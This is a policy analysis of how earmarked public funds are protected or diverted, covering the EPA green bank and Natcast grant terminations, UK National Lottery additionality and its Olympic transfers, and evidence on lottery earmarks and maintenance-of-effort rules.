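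The sixth, Judge Patricia Millett, voted to block the terminations but thought courts probably could not make EPA keep running the program. Congress had canceled the fund's administrative budget, and a judge could not order the agency to use other money instead. A legislature can therefore hamper a large program by canceling the much smaller budget for its staff.

The four dissenting judges thought that EPA could probably now terminate the grants without breaking the 2022 law. One of them, Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan, would have sided with the grantees if Congress had not repealed it. Seven of the ten judges would therefore have blocked the terminations under the original law. The court divided 5 to 5 on whether that law still limits what EPA may do to the grants in future, or only the grant agreements do.

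If EPA recovers the money, it will probably not go to other clean energy projects, because the grant deadline has passed and the law behind the program has been repealed.

### Why it matters whether this is a contract dispute

A grant agreement resembles a contract. Under the Tucker Act, a law on claims against the federal government, contract disputes go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but, unlike an ordinary federal court, it cannot order an agency to reinstate a grant or leave an account alone.

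Suppose a nonprofit has $100 million in a Citibank account and has promised $60 million of it to solar projects. If it wins in a district court, the judge can order EPA and Citibank to let it draw on the account, and the builders get their loans. If it has to go to the claims court, it may wait years for a ruling on what the government owes for breaking the agreement. It might recover staff costs and the cost of a canceled office lease, but because the $100 million was for clean energy and not for the nonprofit's own profit, the court might find that it had lost far less than that. By then, the builders would have looked for money elsewhere or given up.

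The government says the grantees are in the wrong court because their case is about agreements that EPA ended, and the panel that ruled in September 2025 agreed. The grantees say their complaint does not depend on the agreements. They argue that Congress required EPA to run this program, so shutting it down over a policy disagreement breaks the 2022 law and takes over Congress's constitutional power over federal spending.

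The full court ruled for the grantees on the 2022 law but reached no majority on their other arguments, including the constitutional ones, so the repeal is especially dangerous for them. If a court decides that the 2022 law no longer protects the grants, the grantees may have only their agreements left to enforce. According to Columbia Law School, they would then probably have to go to the claims court.

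The government has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the case belongs in the claims court and whether a repealed law can support the injunction. The justices recently sided with the administration over canceled health research and teacher training grants, so the grantees have reason to worry. A loss would affect many programs besides clean energy. Bob Wagman, who heads the claims court's bar association, told Phillis he would hate to think that the government could support only programs with "a four-year life."

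### Natcast and the semiconductor center

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for semiconductor research and required the Commerce Department to establish a national technology center as a consortium of government and industry. The department chose to have a new private nonprofit run it. One aim was to keep long-term research "separated from the vagaries of annual government funding," a former member of the department's industry advisory committee said in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025). Another was for the center to eventually fund itself. Some of the people involved cited imec, a Belgian research center that began in 1984 with only government money and by 2024 got three-quarters of its budget from industry.

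Trustees chosen by a department-appointed committee incorporated the nonprofit, later named Natcast, in Delaware in October 2023. On January 16, 2025, four days before the change of president, Natcast signed a ten-year agreement with the department for up to $7.4 billion. The department had to make payments every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. The department also gave up the government's usual right to end a contract for convenience, meaning without showing that the other side had done anything wrong.

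Natcast therefore had a private board, a signed contract and a promise of payment that the next administration could not easily cancel. But it did not yet have most of the promised money, whereas ClearWay Minnesota already owned its tobacco money under a court judgment.

### The grounds for canceling Natcast's agreement

On August 25, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Natcast that the agreement had been void from the start (Lutnick 2025, *Natcast CEO Letter*). He relied on the Government Corporation Control Act, a 1945 law that allows an agency to set up a corporation to act for it only if Congress has specifically authorized this. He argued that if Natcast's creation was illegal, the department owed it nothing and the limits on termination did not matter.

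The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out the argument a week later in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). Commerce officials had announced the nonprofit before it existed and picked the committee that chose its trustees. They gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook with ready-to-file incorporation papers and model bylaws, which the trustees largely adopted. On these facts, the office concluded that the Commerce Department had created Natcast, even though private people signed the papers.

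The lawyers had a good case. The CHIPS Act does not mention a corporation to run the center, but it does tell the energy secretary to set up a nonprofit foundation for other purposes, so Congress evidently knew how to authorize one. GAO had also concluded in 1998 that an agency could not get around the 1945 law by having another organization do the incorporating. But the Office of Legal Counsel had itself told the Biden administration, informally and with warnings about the legal risk, that the plan complied. It withdrew that advice in its opinion against Natcast.

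Lutnick also complained of conflicts of interest. One trustee, while a senior adviser to the previous commerce secretary, had helped choose members of the committee that then made her a trustee. Natcast's chief executive and board chair had both sat on the department's industry advisory committee. People who design a multibillion-dollar institution should not normally end up running it, even if they are well qualified. But Lutnick went much further in a Commerce Department news release, calling Natcast a "slush fund" that had done nothing but enrich "Biden loyalists." He gave no example of misspent money in either the release or his letter.

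The Office of Legal Counsel noted that if the department kept significant control over Natcast's operations, it might break the 1945 law in another way, and if it did not, it might have unconstitutionally delegated government power to a private body. The office left the delegation question open because it thought Natcast's creation was illegal in any case. Almost any fund that an agency makes independent without help from Congress would face the same problem, since the independence that protects it from the next administration also weakens its legal basis.

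People who had served on Natcast's board or overseen it from federal agencies gave Zhang a different account. Some agreed that the department had too little control, but a former board member thought it had too much, because it could veto any of Natcast's programs. According to one source, the department's new leaders had used their power over approvals to hold up the research agenda, new awards and the planned facilities for months before Lutnick sent his letter.

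### Where the chip money went

Lutnick announced that he was clawing back $7.4 billion, but almost none of it had left the government. The Commerce Department told the Office of Legal Counsel that Natcast had drawn down only $50 million. The office's lawyers wrote that they would normally worry about people who had relied on its earlier advice. They reasoned that because so little money had been paid out, apparently only Natcast had relied on it, and its leaders had known the risks.

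GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that the department recovered most of what it had paid Natcast, but not the $64.1 million that had already gone to third parties for leases and other closeout costs. That amount is higher than the $50 million in the legal opinion, perhaps because the two agencies counted different payments or dates. By either figure, Natcast had received only a small fraction of the $7.4 billion.

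Natcast laid off its staff and stopped operating in September 2025. Its collapse ended an $825 million award for a facility in Albany, New York, where companies could have shared the expensive machines that print the most advanced chips. Plans for a prototyping plant in Arizona and a design center in California ended too.

The canceled money stayed with the Commerce Department, which began taking applications for new projects that September. It asked particularly for work on artificial intelligence, quantum technology and biotechnology, among other fields, and told companies that it might want a financial return. By mid-July 2026 it had made three awards from the semiconductor research money:

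| Company | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | Using AI to develop new materials for chipmaking |
| I-Pulse | $250 million | Chips that work in harsh environments |
| xLight | $150 million | A new light source for printing chips |

All three companies agreed to give the government shares. The department also announced preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing. In late July, NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the program, announced another round of awards, again in exchange for shares (NIST, 2026).

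Some of these projects may be good investments, and the first three are clearly about semiconductors. A former Commerce official told Zhang that there might be no right or wrong choice between spending the money quickly through companies and building an institution to last for decades. But Congress made that choice when it required a center with shared research, training programs and an investment fund. GAO found that the department had not explained whether or how its new awards fit the programs in the law.

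In April 2026 the department published a charter under which it would run the center itself. By May it had not contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation about taking part, although the law gives all three a role. GAO estimated that the department had lost at least two years of planning by changing its approach. Commerce officials told GAO they had made the change to match the administration's priorities. This suggests that the legal defect was not their only reason, since they could have replaced Natcast and kept its plans for the facilities.

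### Canceled energy awards to states

The Energy Department has also canceled grants it had obligated but not fully paid. *States sue Trump admin for revoked energy funds* (Farah, 2026) reports that thirteen states sued in February 2026 over about $2.7 billion in awards under the Inflation Reduction Act and the 2021 infrastructure law. The department had reviewed its awards one by one under a May 2025 memo, which it said was meant to find waste and protect national security. The states call the review a pretext and a "back-up plan," adopted after the administration failed to persuade Congress to rescind money agencies had already obligated.

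In *California v. Wright*, as in the green bank case, the government argued that claims over canceled grants belong in the claims court. On July 2, 2026, a federal district court in California refused to transfer them, according to the Climate Litigation Database. It relied on a law that bars the claims court from hearing a case while another court is considering a claim based on the same facts. The judge also let the states pursue their request to strike down the memo and prevent future cancellations. She treated one of their main claims as constitutional because it rested on Congress's spending laws, not on the terms of any grant.

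The same law could hinder other grantees. A state might want a district court to stop the cancellations and the claims court to pay for past ones, but it generally cannot file in the claims court while its district court case is pending. The July ruling did not award the states any money. The judge postponed deciding whether their claims over past cancellations could proceed, because the government had 60 days to appeal her refusal to transfer those claims.

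## UK National Lottery money and the additionality principle

The American grantees had signed agreements that they could ask a court to enforce, but the charities, arts groups and sports clubs that depend on the UK National Lottery have no such agreement about its future income. They rely on statutory percentages that ministers can change, and on the principle that lottery money should not replace government spending, known as additionality.

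### From the ticket to the grant

The lottery held its first draw in November 1994. A private company, currently Allwyn, runs it under a license that lasts until January 2034. Over the license period, the government expects each £1 of ticket sales to provide about 56p in prizes, 23p for good causes and 12p in lottery duty, according to UK Fundraising's *Government launches call for evidence on how National Lottery good cause funding*. The rest goes to retailers, running costs and Allwyn's profit. Lottery duty is an ordinary tax and is not earmarked.

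Money for good causes goes into the National Lottery Distribution Fund. Allwyn pays in a fixed yearly sum that rises with inflation, a percentage of its surplus, and any prizes unclaimed after 180 days. The fund earns interest until 12 public bodies, known as distributors, draw on it to pay grants. According to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *National Lottery Distribution Fund Annual report and accounts* (2025), the fund took in about £1.8 billion from the lottery in the year to March 2025. It ended the year with £1.9 billion, but the distributors already owed £2.5 billion in grants, so a minister who took the balance would be taking money promised to grant recipients.

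The fund that holds lottery money for good causes is what Americans would call a budget trust fund, though it doesn't have that name. *Distribution of the Net Proceeds of the National Lottery* (2018), the part of the 1993 lottery act that covers good causes, places the fund "under the control and management of the Secretary of State," meaning the culture secretary. The act gives 40 percent of the money to charity, health, education and the environment, all through one distributor, now called The National Lottery Community Fund. The arts, sport and heritage get 20 percent each.

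The culture secretary has wide powers over these arrangements:

| Power | Main limits in the act |
|---|---|
| Change the percentages | Each cause must get at least 5 percent, and the total must be 100 |
| Move money from one distributor to another | The purpose must stay the same, and the minister must consult those affected |
| Direct what distributors take into account | The minister must consult the distributor |
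| Decide when to pay distributors, and how much | The money must come from that distributor's share |

A government could cut the arts share from 20 to 5 percent without a new act. The minister would need only an order, a short piece of secondary legislation that MPs can approve in one debate. On £1.8 billion of income, the arts would then get £90 million a year instead of £360 million.

But the minister would have to give the other £270 million to another good cause, because the percentages must add up to 100. Moving it into the general budget would require a new act. This protects the money against a sweep, but much less against substitution, because two of the permitted causes, health and education, are already among the government's largest areas of spending.

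### A duty to write a report

Since 2006, the act has covered additionality only through a reporting requirement. Each distributor's annual report must set out its "policy and practice" on the principle that lottery money should support whole projects or parts of projects "for which funds would be unlikely to be made available" by the government or the devolved administrations. The official notes to the *National Lottery Act 2006* describe this as a requirement to include a statement. A distributor that reported a weak policy, or several exceptions to a strong one, would apparently have met it.

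The other documents do little to make the principle binding. Since 2012, ministers' directions have told the Community Fund to "take into account" that its grants should "be distinct from the work of other funders." DCMS's *The National Lottery Community Fund framework document* (2025) repeats that the fund will take additionality into account, but adds that the document itself "does not convey any legal powers or responsibilities." The fund sets itself a stricter standard in its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), which states that all its funding decisions "must comply with the additionality principle."

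A charity that objected to a grant could ask a court to review it, but the distributor would probably win if it could show it had considered the additionality principle. The culture secretary can remove a distributor that disobeys directions. But the government saves money when lottery grants replace its own spending, so ministers have the least reason to punish distributors for allowing this.

The larger weakness is that the duty falls on the distributors, who cannot control what the government does with its own money. Connecticut must maintain its addiction budget before it can spend opioid money, but no clause requires UK ministers to maintain ordinary spending on the arts or youth clubs. Under the principle's wording, a cut can even make a lottery grant permissible. If the government ends a museum's grant in April, government funding for the museum is "unlikely" by May, and a lottery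 grant in its place would satisfy the test.

### Health and education become good causes

The Conservative government that founded the lottery chose causes that are usually among the last to receive tax money. The arts, sport, heritage, charities and a commission for projects to mark the millennium each received 20 percent of the money for these causes. At first, the money went on capital schemes such as new buildings. Peter Brooke, the minister who took the bill through Parliament, later told MPs that additionality was fundamental to the decision to fund capital schemes. A one-off building is easier to distinguish from a government's regular spending than a salary is.

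In 1998 the Labour government added a sixth good cause, which covered health, education and the environment, and created the New Opportunities Fund to distribute its money. It took the new fund's money equally from four of the existing causes, and later gave it the millennium commission's share as well. These were the percentages at each stage:

| Good cause | 1994 | After the 1998 change | From August 2001 | Today |
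|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 20 | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 20 |
| Sport | 20 | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 20 |
| Heritage | 20 | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 20 |
| Charities | 20 | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 40, shared with the row below |
| Health, education, environment | none | 13⅓ | 33⅓ | |
| Millennium projects | 20 | 20 | none | none |

MPs debated the 2001 increase on December 18, 2000. According to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, culture secretary Chris Smith argued that the New Opportunities Fund was paying for work "which would not otherwise be funded." The fund had already committed more than £614 million to cancer equipment in hospitals, child care places and computer training for over 160,000 teachers. Smith also cited a survey in which 69 percent of people put health among the most important uses of lottery money. In Hansard (2002), another minister defended the fund on grounds of fairness, arguing that well-staffed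 organizations had become skilled at winning grants and that the benefits were "passing entire communities by."

Robert Maclennan, a Liberal Democrat, answered Smith by quoting the prime minister, Tony Blair, who had said it would be wrong to use lottery money "to pay for things which are the Government's responsibilities." Maclennan asked why computer training for teachers should depend on a lottery when it was plainly central to their job. He also argued that the survey counted against Smith, because Parliament will vote taxes for something as popular as health, and he thought the lottery existed for worthwhile projects that taxpayers would not support.

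Maclennan had the stronger argument. Smith was probably right that many projects had no other funding in 2000, and people in poor areas surely gained from them. But a government that needs trained teachers or working cancer scanners will eventually have to pay for them, while few governments will ever have to build an opera house. Smith did not explain how to tell a new service from one that the health or education budget would have covered a year or two later.

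The Conservatives objected mainly to government control. Formally, the fund made its own decisions, like any other distributor. Brooke had reason to doubt this, because the health secretary had written to him about which cancer services in his constituency would receive grants before the fund told him. The Conservative spokesman, Peter Ainsworth, also said that the arts and sports councils for England had each lost nearly £100 million of lottery money since the 1997 election, partly because of the new fund.

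### The Big Lottery Fund and the arts "firewall"

The 2006 act put lottery funding for charity, health, education and the environment under one distributor, the Big Lottery Fund, which has used the name National Lottery Community Fund since 2019. The fund received half of all lottery money for good causes. The act merged the money for charities with the money most open to substitution, but it also introduced the reporting duty, which made substitution slightly easier to see.

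Complaints about the new distributor intensified after the 2010 election, when a Conservative-led coalition took office. In a debate that July, recorded in Hansard's *National Lottery Reform* (2010), the Conservative MP Mark Field said the Big Lottery Fund was paying for health and education projects that general taxes should cover. The minister, John Penrose, agreed there were "question marks" over a small number of its grants. He refused to abolish the fund but promised to concentrate its spending on voluntary and community groups, which already received about 92 percent of its money.

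Labour MPs defended the other 8 percent by arguing that a parents' group that wants an after-school club often has to apply through the school, which makes the application look like a request to fund public education. This is a fair point about small grants. The type of recipient is an imperfect guide to whether a grant replaces government spending, since a charity can also take over a service that a council has stopped funding.

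The boundary between lottery and government funding is still unclear. The Community Fund and DCMS jointly pay for the Million Hours Fund, a program for young people. DCMS is contributing £8 million to its £19 million third phase, and the Community Fund is contributing £11 million, presumably from the lottery. The phrase "aspects of projects" allows this kind of split, but a government that values the program enough to contribute £8 million might have contributed more if the Community Fund had declined.

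The coalition also planned to return the arts, sport and heritage shares to 20 percent each, worth roughly £50 million a year to each. (Penrose told MPs that these shares had fallen to help pay for the Olympics. This was wrong, because the *National Lottery etc. Act 1993* already set the lower shares in December 2006, more than two years before the Olympic transfers began.) Meanwhile, the department was planning to cut its own spending by up to 40 percent. Paul Farrelly, a Labour MP, asked how much of the new lottery money would just replace arts grants the department withdrew.

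Penrose replied that there should be "a firewall between the two," and that ministers were being "scrupulously careful" to respect it. Another Labour MP then asked whether an arts group that lost its grant could apply to the lottery to replace the money. Penrose said anyone could apply, but he expected distributors to look very carefully at a straight replacement. He added that each distributor's chief executive had to sign a yearly statement that the distributor had respected additionality.

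That safeguard covers only individual grants. It could stop the Arts Council from giving a theater exactly what the department had just taken away, but not prevent the department from cutting its arts budget by £50 million, knowing that lottery money for the arts was about to rise by the same amount.

### What school lotteries added in the United States

Some American states earmark their lottery profits for schools and others do not, so comparing them is one way to estimate what a government would have spent without lottery money.

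Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, compared changes in school spending across US states over time. They estimated that each $1 of earmarked lottery profit raised school spending by 50 to 70 cents. The other 30 to 50 cents in effect paid for something else.

The comparison is observational, so it could be biased in either direction. Voters who approve a lottery for schools may want more school spending anyway, which would make the earmark look more effective than it was. A state might also turn to a lottery because its school budget is in trouble, which would make the earmark look less effective.

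In *Supplement or Supplant?*, Bell, Wehde and Stucky (2020) studied lottery earmarks for colleges and universities. Where legislatures adopted these earmarks, state appropriations for higher education rose by about 5 percent and scholarships based on grades more than doubled, but aid based on financial need fell by about 12 percent.

These estimates do not apply directly to Britain, where lottery money reaches thousands of small groups as well as public services. Lottery money can replace government funding for a school, but not for a village hall that has never had a government grant. The American results are therefore most relevant to the health and education grants that Britain added in 1998. They suggest that those grants probably increased total spending on these services, but by less than the amount granted.

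### £2.2 billion for the Olympics

The largest diversion of lottery money was to the London 2012 Olympic and Paralympic Games. In 2003, two years before London was chosen to host them, the culture secretary, Tessa Jowell, told MPs that the lottery would contribute up to £1.5 billion. Hansard (2003) records that half was to come from new Olympic-themed lottery games and £340 million from the sports distributors' planned spending. If ministers needed the rest, they would reduce what other good causes received after 2009.

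On March 15, 2007, Jowell announced that the public cost of the Games had risen to £9.325 billion. The lottery would pay another £675 million:

| Source of lottery money | Original plan | After March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic-themed lottery games | £750 million | £750 million |
| Sports distributors' own budgets | £340 million | £340 million |
| Transfers from the distribution fund | £410 million | £1,085 million |
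| Total | £1,500 million | £2,175 million |

Only part of the £2.175 billion was a loss to other causes. The £340 million went to sport, as the act intended. People who bought tickets for an Olympic lottery game knew what the money was for, though many would otherwise have bought an ordinary ticket. Camelot, the lottery's operator at the time, expected £575 million of the £750 million to come from this switching, according to the London Assembly's *The Impact of the 2012 Games on Lottery Funding in London* (2008). Adding that to the transfers gives a loss of about £1.66 billion. The Assembly put the loss at £1.835 billion because it counted all of the Olympic ticket money.

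A 2004 act already allowed payments from the distribution fund to a separate Olympic fund and made the ordinary percentages subject to that power, so the minister needed only an order. *The Payments into the Olympic Lottery Distribution Fund etc. Order 2008* notes that he had consulted the distributors and the devolved governments, as the law required, but he did not need their consent. A House of Lords committee that checks such orders drew special attention to the draft, and the Commons approved it in January 2008. From February 2009 the government moved the money in quarterly payments, most of them of £73 million.

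Jowell's spokesperson defended the transfers by telling critics that "there is no better cause than the Games." Olympic organizers pointed out that the lottery had always paid for big national projects, and it had given £2.7 billion to mark the millennium, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). But the millennium was one of the five causes in the original act and had its own share of the money, whereas the Olympic transfers came out of the other causes' shares. Gerry Sutcliffe, the lottery minister, said in Leisure Opportunities' *Redirection of Lottery funds under debate* that the schedule would minimize disruption and that the lottery would get back "a substantial part" of its contribution from land sales.

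The government could also say that taxpayers were paying most of the extra cost. The Treasury's contribution rose by £4.9 billion in March 2007, about seven times the lottery's increase.

Even so, the £675 million fails the additionality test more clearly than the original £1.5 billion. In 2003 there was no British Olympics to pay for, and lottery money helped make a bid possible. By 2007 London had won, and the government was the ultimate guarantor of the Games' funding, as the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Fourteenth Report* (2008) explains. If the lottery had not paid the extra £675 million, the Treasury would very probably have had to.

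Charity and community grants lost £425 million, or 63 percent of the diverted money. The groups that missed out cannot be identified, because distributors honoured existing grants and made fewer new ones. The London Assembly expected small groups to suffer most. London had received 24 percent of all lottery grants by value, but only 10 percent of the money in grants of £10,000 or less, so a stadium in east London would do little for small groups, such as drama clubs, elsewhere in the city.

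### The promise to pay it back

In June 2007 the government and the mayor of London, Ken Livingstone, agreed how to share the proceeds from the future sale of the Olympic site. The London Development Agency, which had bought the land, would first recover its costs of about £650 million. The lottery would then get a large share of the profit. The trade magazine Building reported in its headline that repayment would be faster than expected.

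The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, noted in 2008 that the agreement was not legally binding. It calculated that land sales would have to raise £1.8 billion for the lottery to recover its £675 million. Parliament's Culture, Media and Sport Committee doubted that sales would raise that much, because property prices had begun to fall, but it welcomed the size of the lottery's share.

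On March 29, 2012, the culture secretary and the Greater London Authority, which the mayor leads, signed a legal agreement on the land receipts. This dealt with the first objection but not the second. The agreement entitles the distributors to a share of whatever the land brings in, paid through the department. They are owed no fixed sum, have no due date and receive no interest, so the £675 million differs from an ordinary loan, though the press and campaigners often call it one.

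They also have no say over when the land is sold. When the Public Accounts Committee returned to the subject after the Games, its chair, Margaret Hodge, said the lottery had "little influence" over the body developing the park, according to UK Fundraising's *Lottery funding for Olympics should be returned to good causes*. A developer may have good reasons to wait for higher prices or build cheaper homes, but either choice delays or reduces what the good causes get.

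The forecasts have changed several times since then:

| Date of forecast | When repayment would come | How much |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, Public Accounts Committee | End of the 2020s | Some of it |
| January 2015, government minister | From the early 2020s | £675 million |
| July 2026, Community Fund's accounts | From 2030 | "Substantially lower" than £675 million |

The 2015 forecast came from Lord Gardiner, who was winding up the Olympic fund. He told the House of Lords that distributors were also getting £148 million left over in the fund, including £69 million from the sale of the athletes' village (Hansard, 2015). That money did go back to the good causes. Gardiner added it to the £675 million and concluded that the good causes would eventually recover about 38 percent of the lottery's whole contribution. He acknowledged that some causes had gone without, but argued that the benefits to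 sport, tourism and east London outweighed this, and that all the main parties had supported the decision.

By August 2026, 14 years after the Games, the Community Fund had received none of the land money, according to Civil Society's *Government to return 'substantially' less than £675m borrowed for Olympics, report predicts* (2026). The Fund's accounts give no estimate of what it is owed because the timing and amount are too uncertain. DCMS told Civil Society that the payments depended on land sales, which the Greater London Authority said had not happened. The authority blamed inflation, construction delays and changes in house prices, and now expects to pay DCMS a share of the net proceeds in 2029. It added that the Games had brought billions of pounds of investment to east London. That is probably true, but the investment does not help charities elsewhere in the UK.

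Even full repayment would be worth much less than what the good causes lost. If prices rise by an average of 3 percent a year between 2011 and 2030, £675 million in 2030 will buy what £385 million bought in 2011.

The Community Fund has had a similar experience with the Millennium Dome. It inherited a right to part of the proceeds from land around the Dome, on the Greenwich Peninsula. It has received £12.2 million so far, and the total it expects by 2040 fell from £44.8 million to £21.9 million in the past year.

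The Directory of Social Change's *Will we ever get a Big Lottery Refund?* argues that the government should repay the distributors in full now, whatever happens to the land. The Directory, a charity that supports other charities, has campaigned for this for more than a decade. Its proposal would move the property risk to the government, which chose to take the money and can wait far more easily than the distributors can. But the Treasury would have to find £675 million at once, and no minister has yet agreed to this.

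### The 2026 review

On July 1, 2026, the government opened a public consultation on how distributors award lottery money and what they should fund. In DCMS's *National Lottery Good Causes* (2026), it asked how funding could "better align with modern priorities," reach the areas that need it most and involve less bureaucracy. The minister responsible, Baroness Twycross, wrote that the system had hardly changed since 1994 and was "showing its age." She thought too many decisions were made far from the communities they affected.

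The consultation document reaffirms additionality and the independence of distributors from ministers. It proposes no change to the current shares, which are 40 percent for the community causes and 20 percent for each of the other three, but its questions about what the money should pay for could lead to one. UK Fundraising's summary mentions no plan to strengthen the law on additionality, for example by requiring departments to show that they have not cut their own spending.

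Asking the public what it wants raises the same problem as Smith's survey did in 2000. People asked about priorities tend to choose health and schools, so a government that followed their answers closely would move lottery money toward services it already has to fund. The document also suggests small grants chosen by local people, which carry less of this risk because few of them would pay for anything in a government budget.

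The consultation was not meant to cover the Olympic money, so the Directory of Social Change gave charities a paragraph about the £675 million to paste into their answer to the last question, which asked if they had anything else to add.

Responses closed on September 23. Keir Starmer's government had begun the review, but by then Andy Burnham had replaced him as prime minister. As of early December 2026, the new government does not appear to have published a response, and the shares are unchanged. Allwyn has committed to doubling the lottery's returns to good causes by 2034, so the government's decision will apply to a growing sum.

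## Which protections held, and against what

The cases so far involve eight kinds of protection. The table below shows how each fared against the six routes of diversion and names the case that best supports each mark. "Held" means the money stayed reserved for its purpose even though a government tried to take it or had a strong reason to. "Untested" means the cases don't establish whether the protection works against that route.

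| Protection | Sweep | Cut at source | Sale of future income | Wider purpose | Withholding | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | Failed: Ohio tobacco endowment | Failed: UK arts lottery share | Untested | Failed: UK lottery, health and education | Failed: foreign aid, 2025 | Mixed: US school lotteries |
| Permanent appropriation | Untested | Failed: prevention fund | Untested | Failed: prevention fund, 2013 | Untested | Failed: prevention fund, 2024 |
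| Advance appropriation | Untested | Failed: public broadcasting | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Settlement terms | Held: opioid settlements | Untested | Untested | Mixed: opioid settlements | Untested | Failed: Blair County drug court |
| Payers' or beneficiaries' property or contract rights | Held: Wisconsin and New Hampshire doctors | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
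| Constitutional or voter protection | Held: Arizona children's fund | Held: Oklahoma trust, 2020 | Untested | Held: Oklahoma trust, 2026 | Untested | Held: Florida tobacco minimum |
| Outside nonprofit | Held: ClearWay Minnesota | Failed: Natcast | Untested | Untested | Mixed: green bank grants | Untested |
| Penalty from a higher government | Failed: 911 fees | Mixed: Rhode Island phone charge | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mixed: special education and welfare |

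Twenty-five of the 48 cells are untested, including the whole column for sales. States raised billions by selling their tobacco payments, but those sales did not test any protection because the 1998 settlement had put no restriction on the money.

### Who has to agree

Protections that held usually required the people who wanted the money to get consent from someone outside their own majority. Oklahoma's legislators had to ask the voters, Minnesota's would have had to persuade a judge, and a state that wants to rewrite its opioid settlement needs the companies to agree. Ohio's legislators, by contrast, needed only the governor's agreement.

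Although Wisconsin's malpractice fund rested on an ordinary statute, that statute had given doctors and patients a property right in the fund. Whether someone owned the money mattered more than what a fund was called or where it was held.

The record of nonprofits is uneven for the same reason. ClearWay already owned its money, while the Commerce Department still held most of Natcast's. The green bank grantees fall in between because they have money in their accounts but mostly can't use it.

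Political support can also protect a fund with little legal protection. Maine's tobacco prevention program and, since 2022, the federal prevention fund are examples.

### Why stopping a sweep does not stop substitution

Four protections held against a sweep. Only constitutional protection also held against substitution, and that required a differently worded clause. Arizona's rule protects the money in a fund, so it does not cover the general budget, where substitution happens. Florida's rule sets an amount that the legislature must spend.

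Protecting a fund from sweeps may even encourage substitution, because the easiest way left for a government to benefit from the money is to cut its ordinary spending on the same purpose. None of the cases measures this effect.

The best figures on substitution come from American lotteries. Evans and Zhang estimated that 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached school districts. They also found that schools got about 30 cents of each dollar in states that put lottery profits in the general fund, so the earmark itself added only 20 to 40 cents. *Does Earmarking Matter?*, a paper from Stanford's economic policy institute, arrives at a similar figure of 36 cents.

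Even that is more than standard economic reasoning predicts. States spend far more on schools than their lotteries earn, so a legislature could completely offset the earmark by cutting other school funding. Perhaps legislators find it awkward to be seen doing so.

Other studies are less encouraging. Jones, in *Education's gambling problem*, found no evidence that states significantly raised education spending after introducing a lottery for it. Private donations to education groups fell, apparently because donors had heard about the new public money. Crowley and Hoffer, in a study for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, found that earmarks did little for the named purpose but increased other government spending. The estimates are observational and disagree, so the evidence is best described as mixed.

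Georgia is one of the more hopeful cases. Its lottery law bans using lottery money to replace existing education funding. In *The Georgia Lottery and State Appropriations for Education*, Lauth and Robbins (2002) compared spending before and after the lottery began and concluded that such substitution had not completely offset the new money. They credited a transparent budget process, the governor's commitment, the design of the programs, and a strong economy that made substitution unnecessary. The ban had therefore not yet been tested in a weak economy, when legislatures usually look for extra money.

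### Rules that keep ordinary spending going

Congress has more experience than the states with rules against substitution. It often attaches a "maintenance of effort" requirement to grants, which makes recipients keep up their own spending to get the federal money. Recipients have mostly complied, but whether the rules have increased spending depends on how Congress and the agencies wrote them.

The strictest example is in special education, on which a school district must generally spend at least as much as it did the year before. GAO's *Special Education* (2015) reports that nearly all districts met this requirement in the 2012–13 school year, although in 2011 about a quarter had expected trouble meeting it. Some did so through exceptions that the law allows.

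The rule discouraged some officials from trying new services that needed extra money for only a year or two, because any increase becomes part of next year's minimum. A district could also struggle to comply for a harmless reason, such as a new state cap on benefits that made each teacher cheaper. And the rule protected special education partly by shifting cuts to general education. In a GAO follow-up survey of districts that had expected trouble complying, more than half of those that had cut general education said the rule was a factor. These cuts also hurt many children with disabilities, who spend much of the day in ordinary classrooms.

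Welfare has a looser rule. Since 1996 each state has had to spend at least 80 percent as much on welfare and related programs as it did in 1994, or 75 percent if it meets certain performance standards. The minimum does not rise with inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 60 percent between 1994 and 2014, so a state at the 80 percent level in 2014 was spending half as much in real terms as in 1994. Until 2006, states' spending stayed close to the minimum, according to GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2016).

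The penalty is much stiffer than the one in the opioid settlements. A state that falls $10 million short loses $10 million of its federal grant the next year, whereas a state that breaks the opioid spending rule by that much risks at most $500,000. But federal officials also let states comply by counting spending by private charities. GAO surveyed the welfare directors of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and 16 reported doing this in fiscal 2015. One state counted the value of food that a food bank gave to poor families. A state can cut its own spending and still meet the requirement if it counts food that the food bank was already giving away.

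Reported welfare spending rose after 2006, but states had a reason to report more. Spending above the minimum can lower the share of recipients they must have in work activities.

A rule that protects past spending does very little in a state that had spent nothing. For a federal program of home visits to new parents, GAO found that states reported spending anywhere from nothing to more than $25 million toward their minimums from 2016 to 2018.

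All of these rules need a base year. If the base moves up every year, as in special education and Connecticut's opioid law, officials become wary of temporary increases. A fixed base loses value to inflation, as with welfare and the prevention fund. Florida's inflation-adjusted tobacco minimum avoids both problems. It also covers a narrower activity than welfare, which leaves less room to count loosely related spending toward the minimum.

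### Buchanan's bargain with taxpayers

Economists have two main accounts of why governments earmark money. The older one comes from James Buchanan's *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963). He treated an earmarked tax as something like a purchase, in which taxpayers see a service and its price together and decide how much they want.

Suppose a voter would choose to pay $16 a year for fire protection and $24 for police. If the town has a separate tax for each, the voter can support exactly those amounts. If it has one general tax that the budget office splits evenly between the two, the voter can only argue for a larger or smaller total. Depending on how much the voter values a little more of each service, the total they prefer might be about $45, which buys more fire protection than they wanted and less policing.

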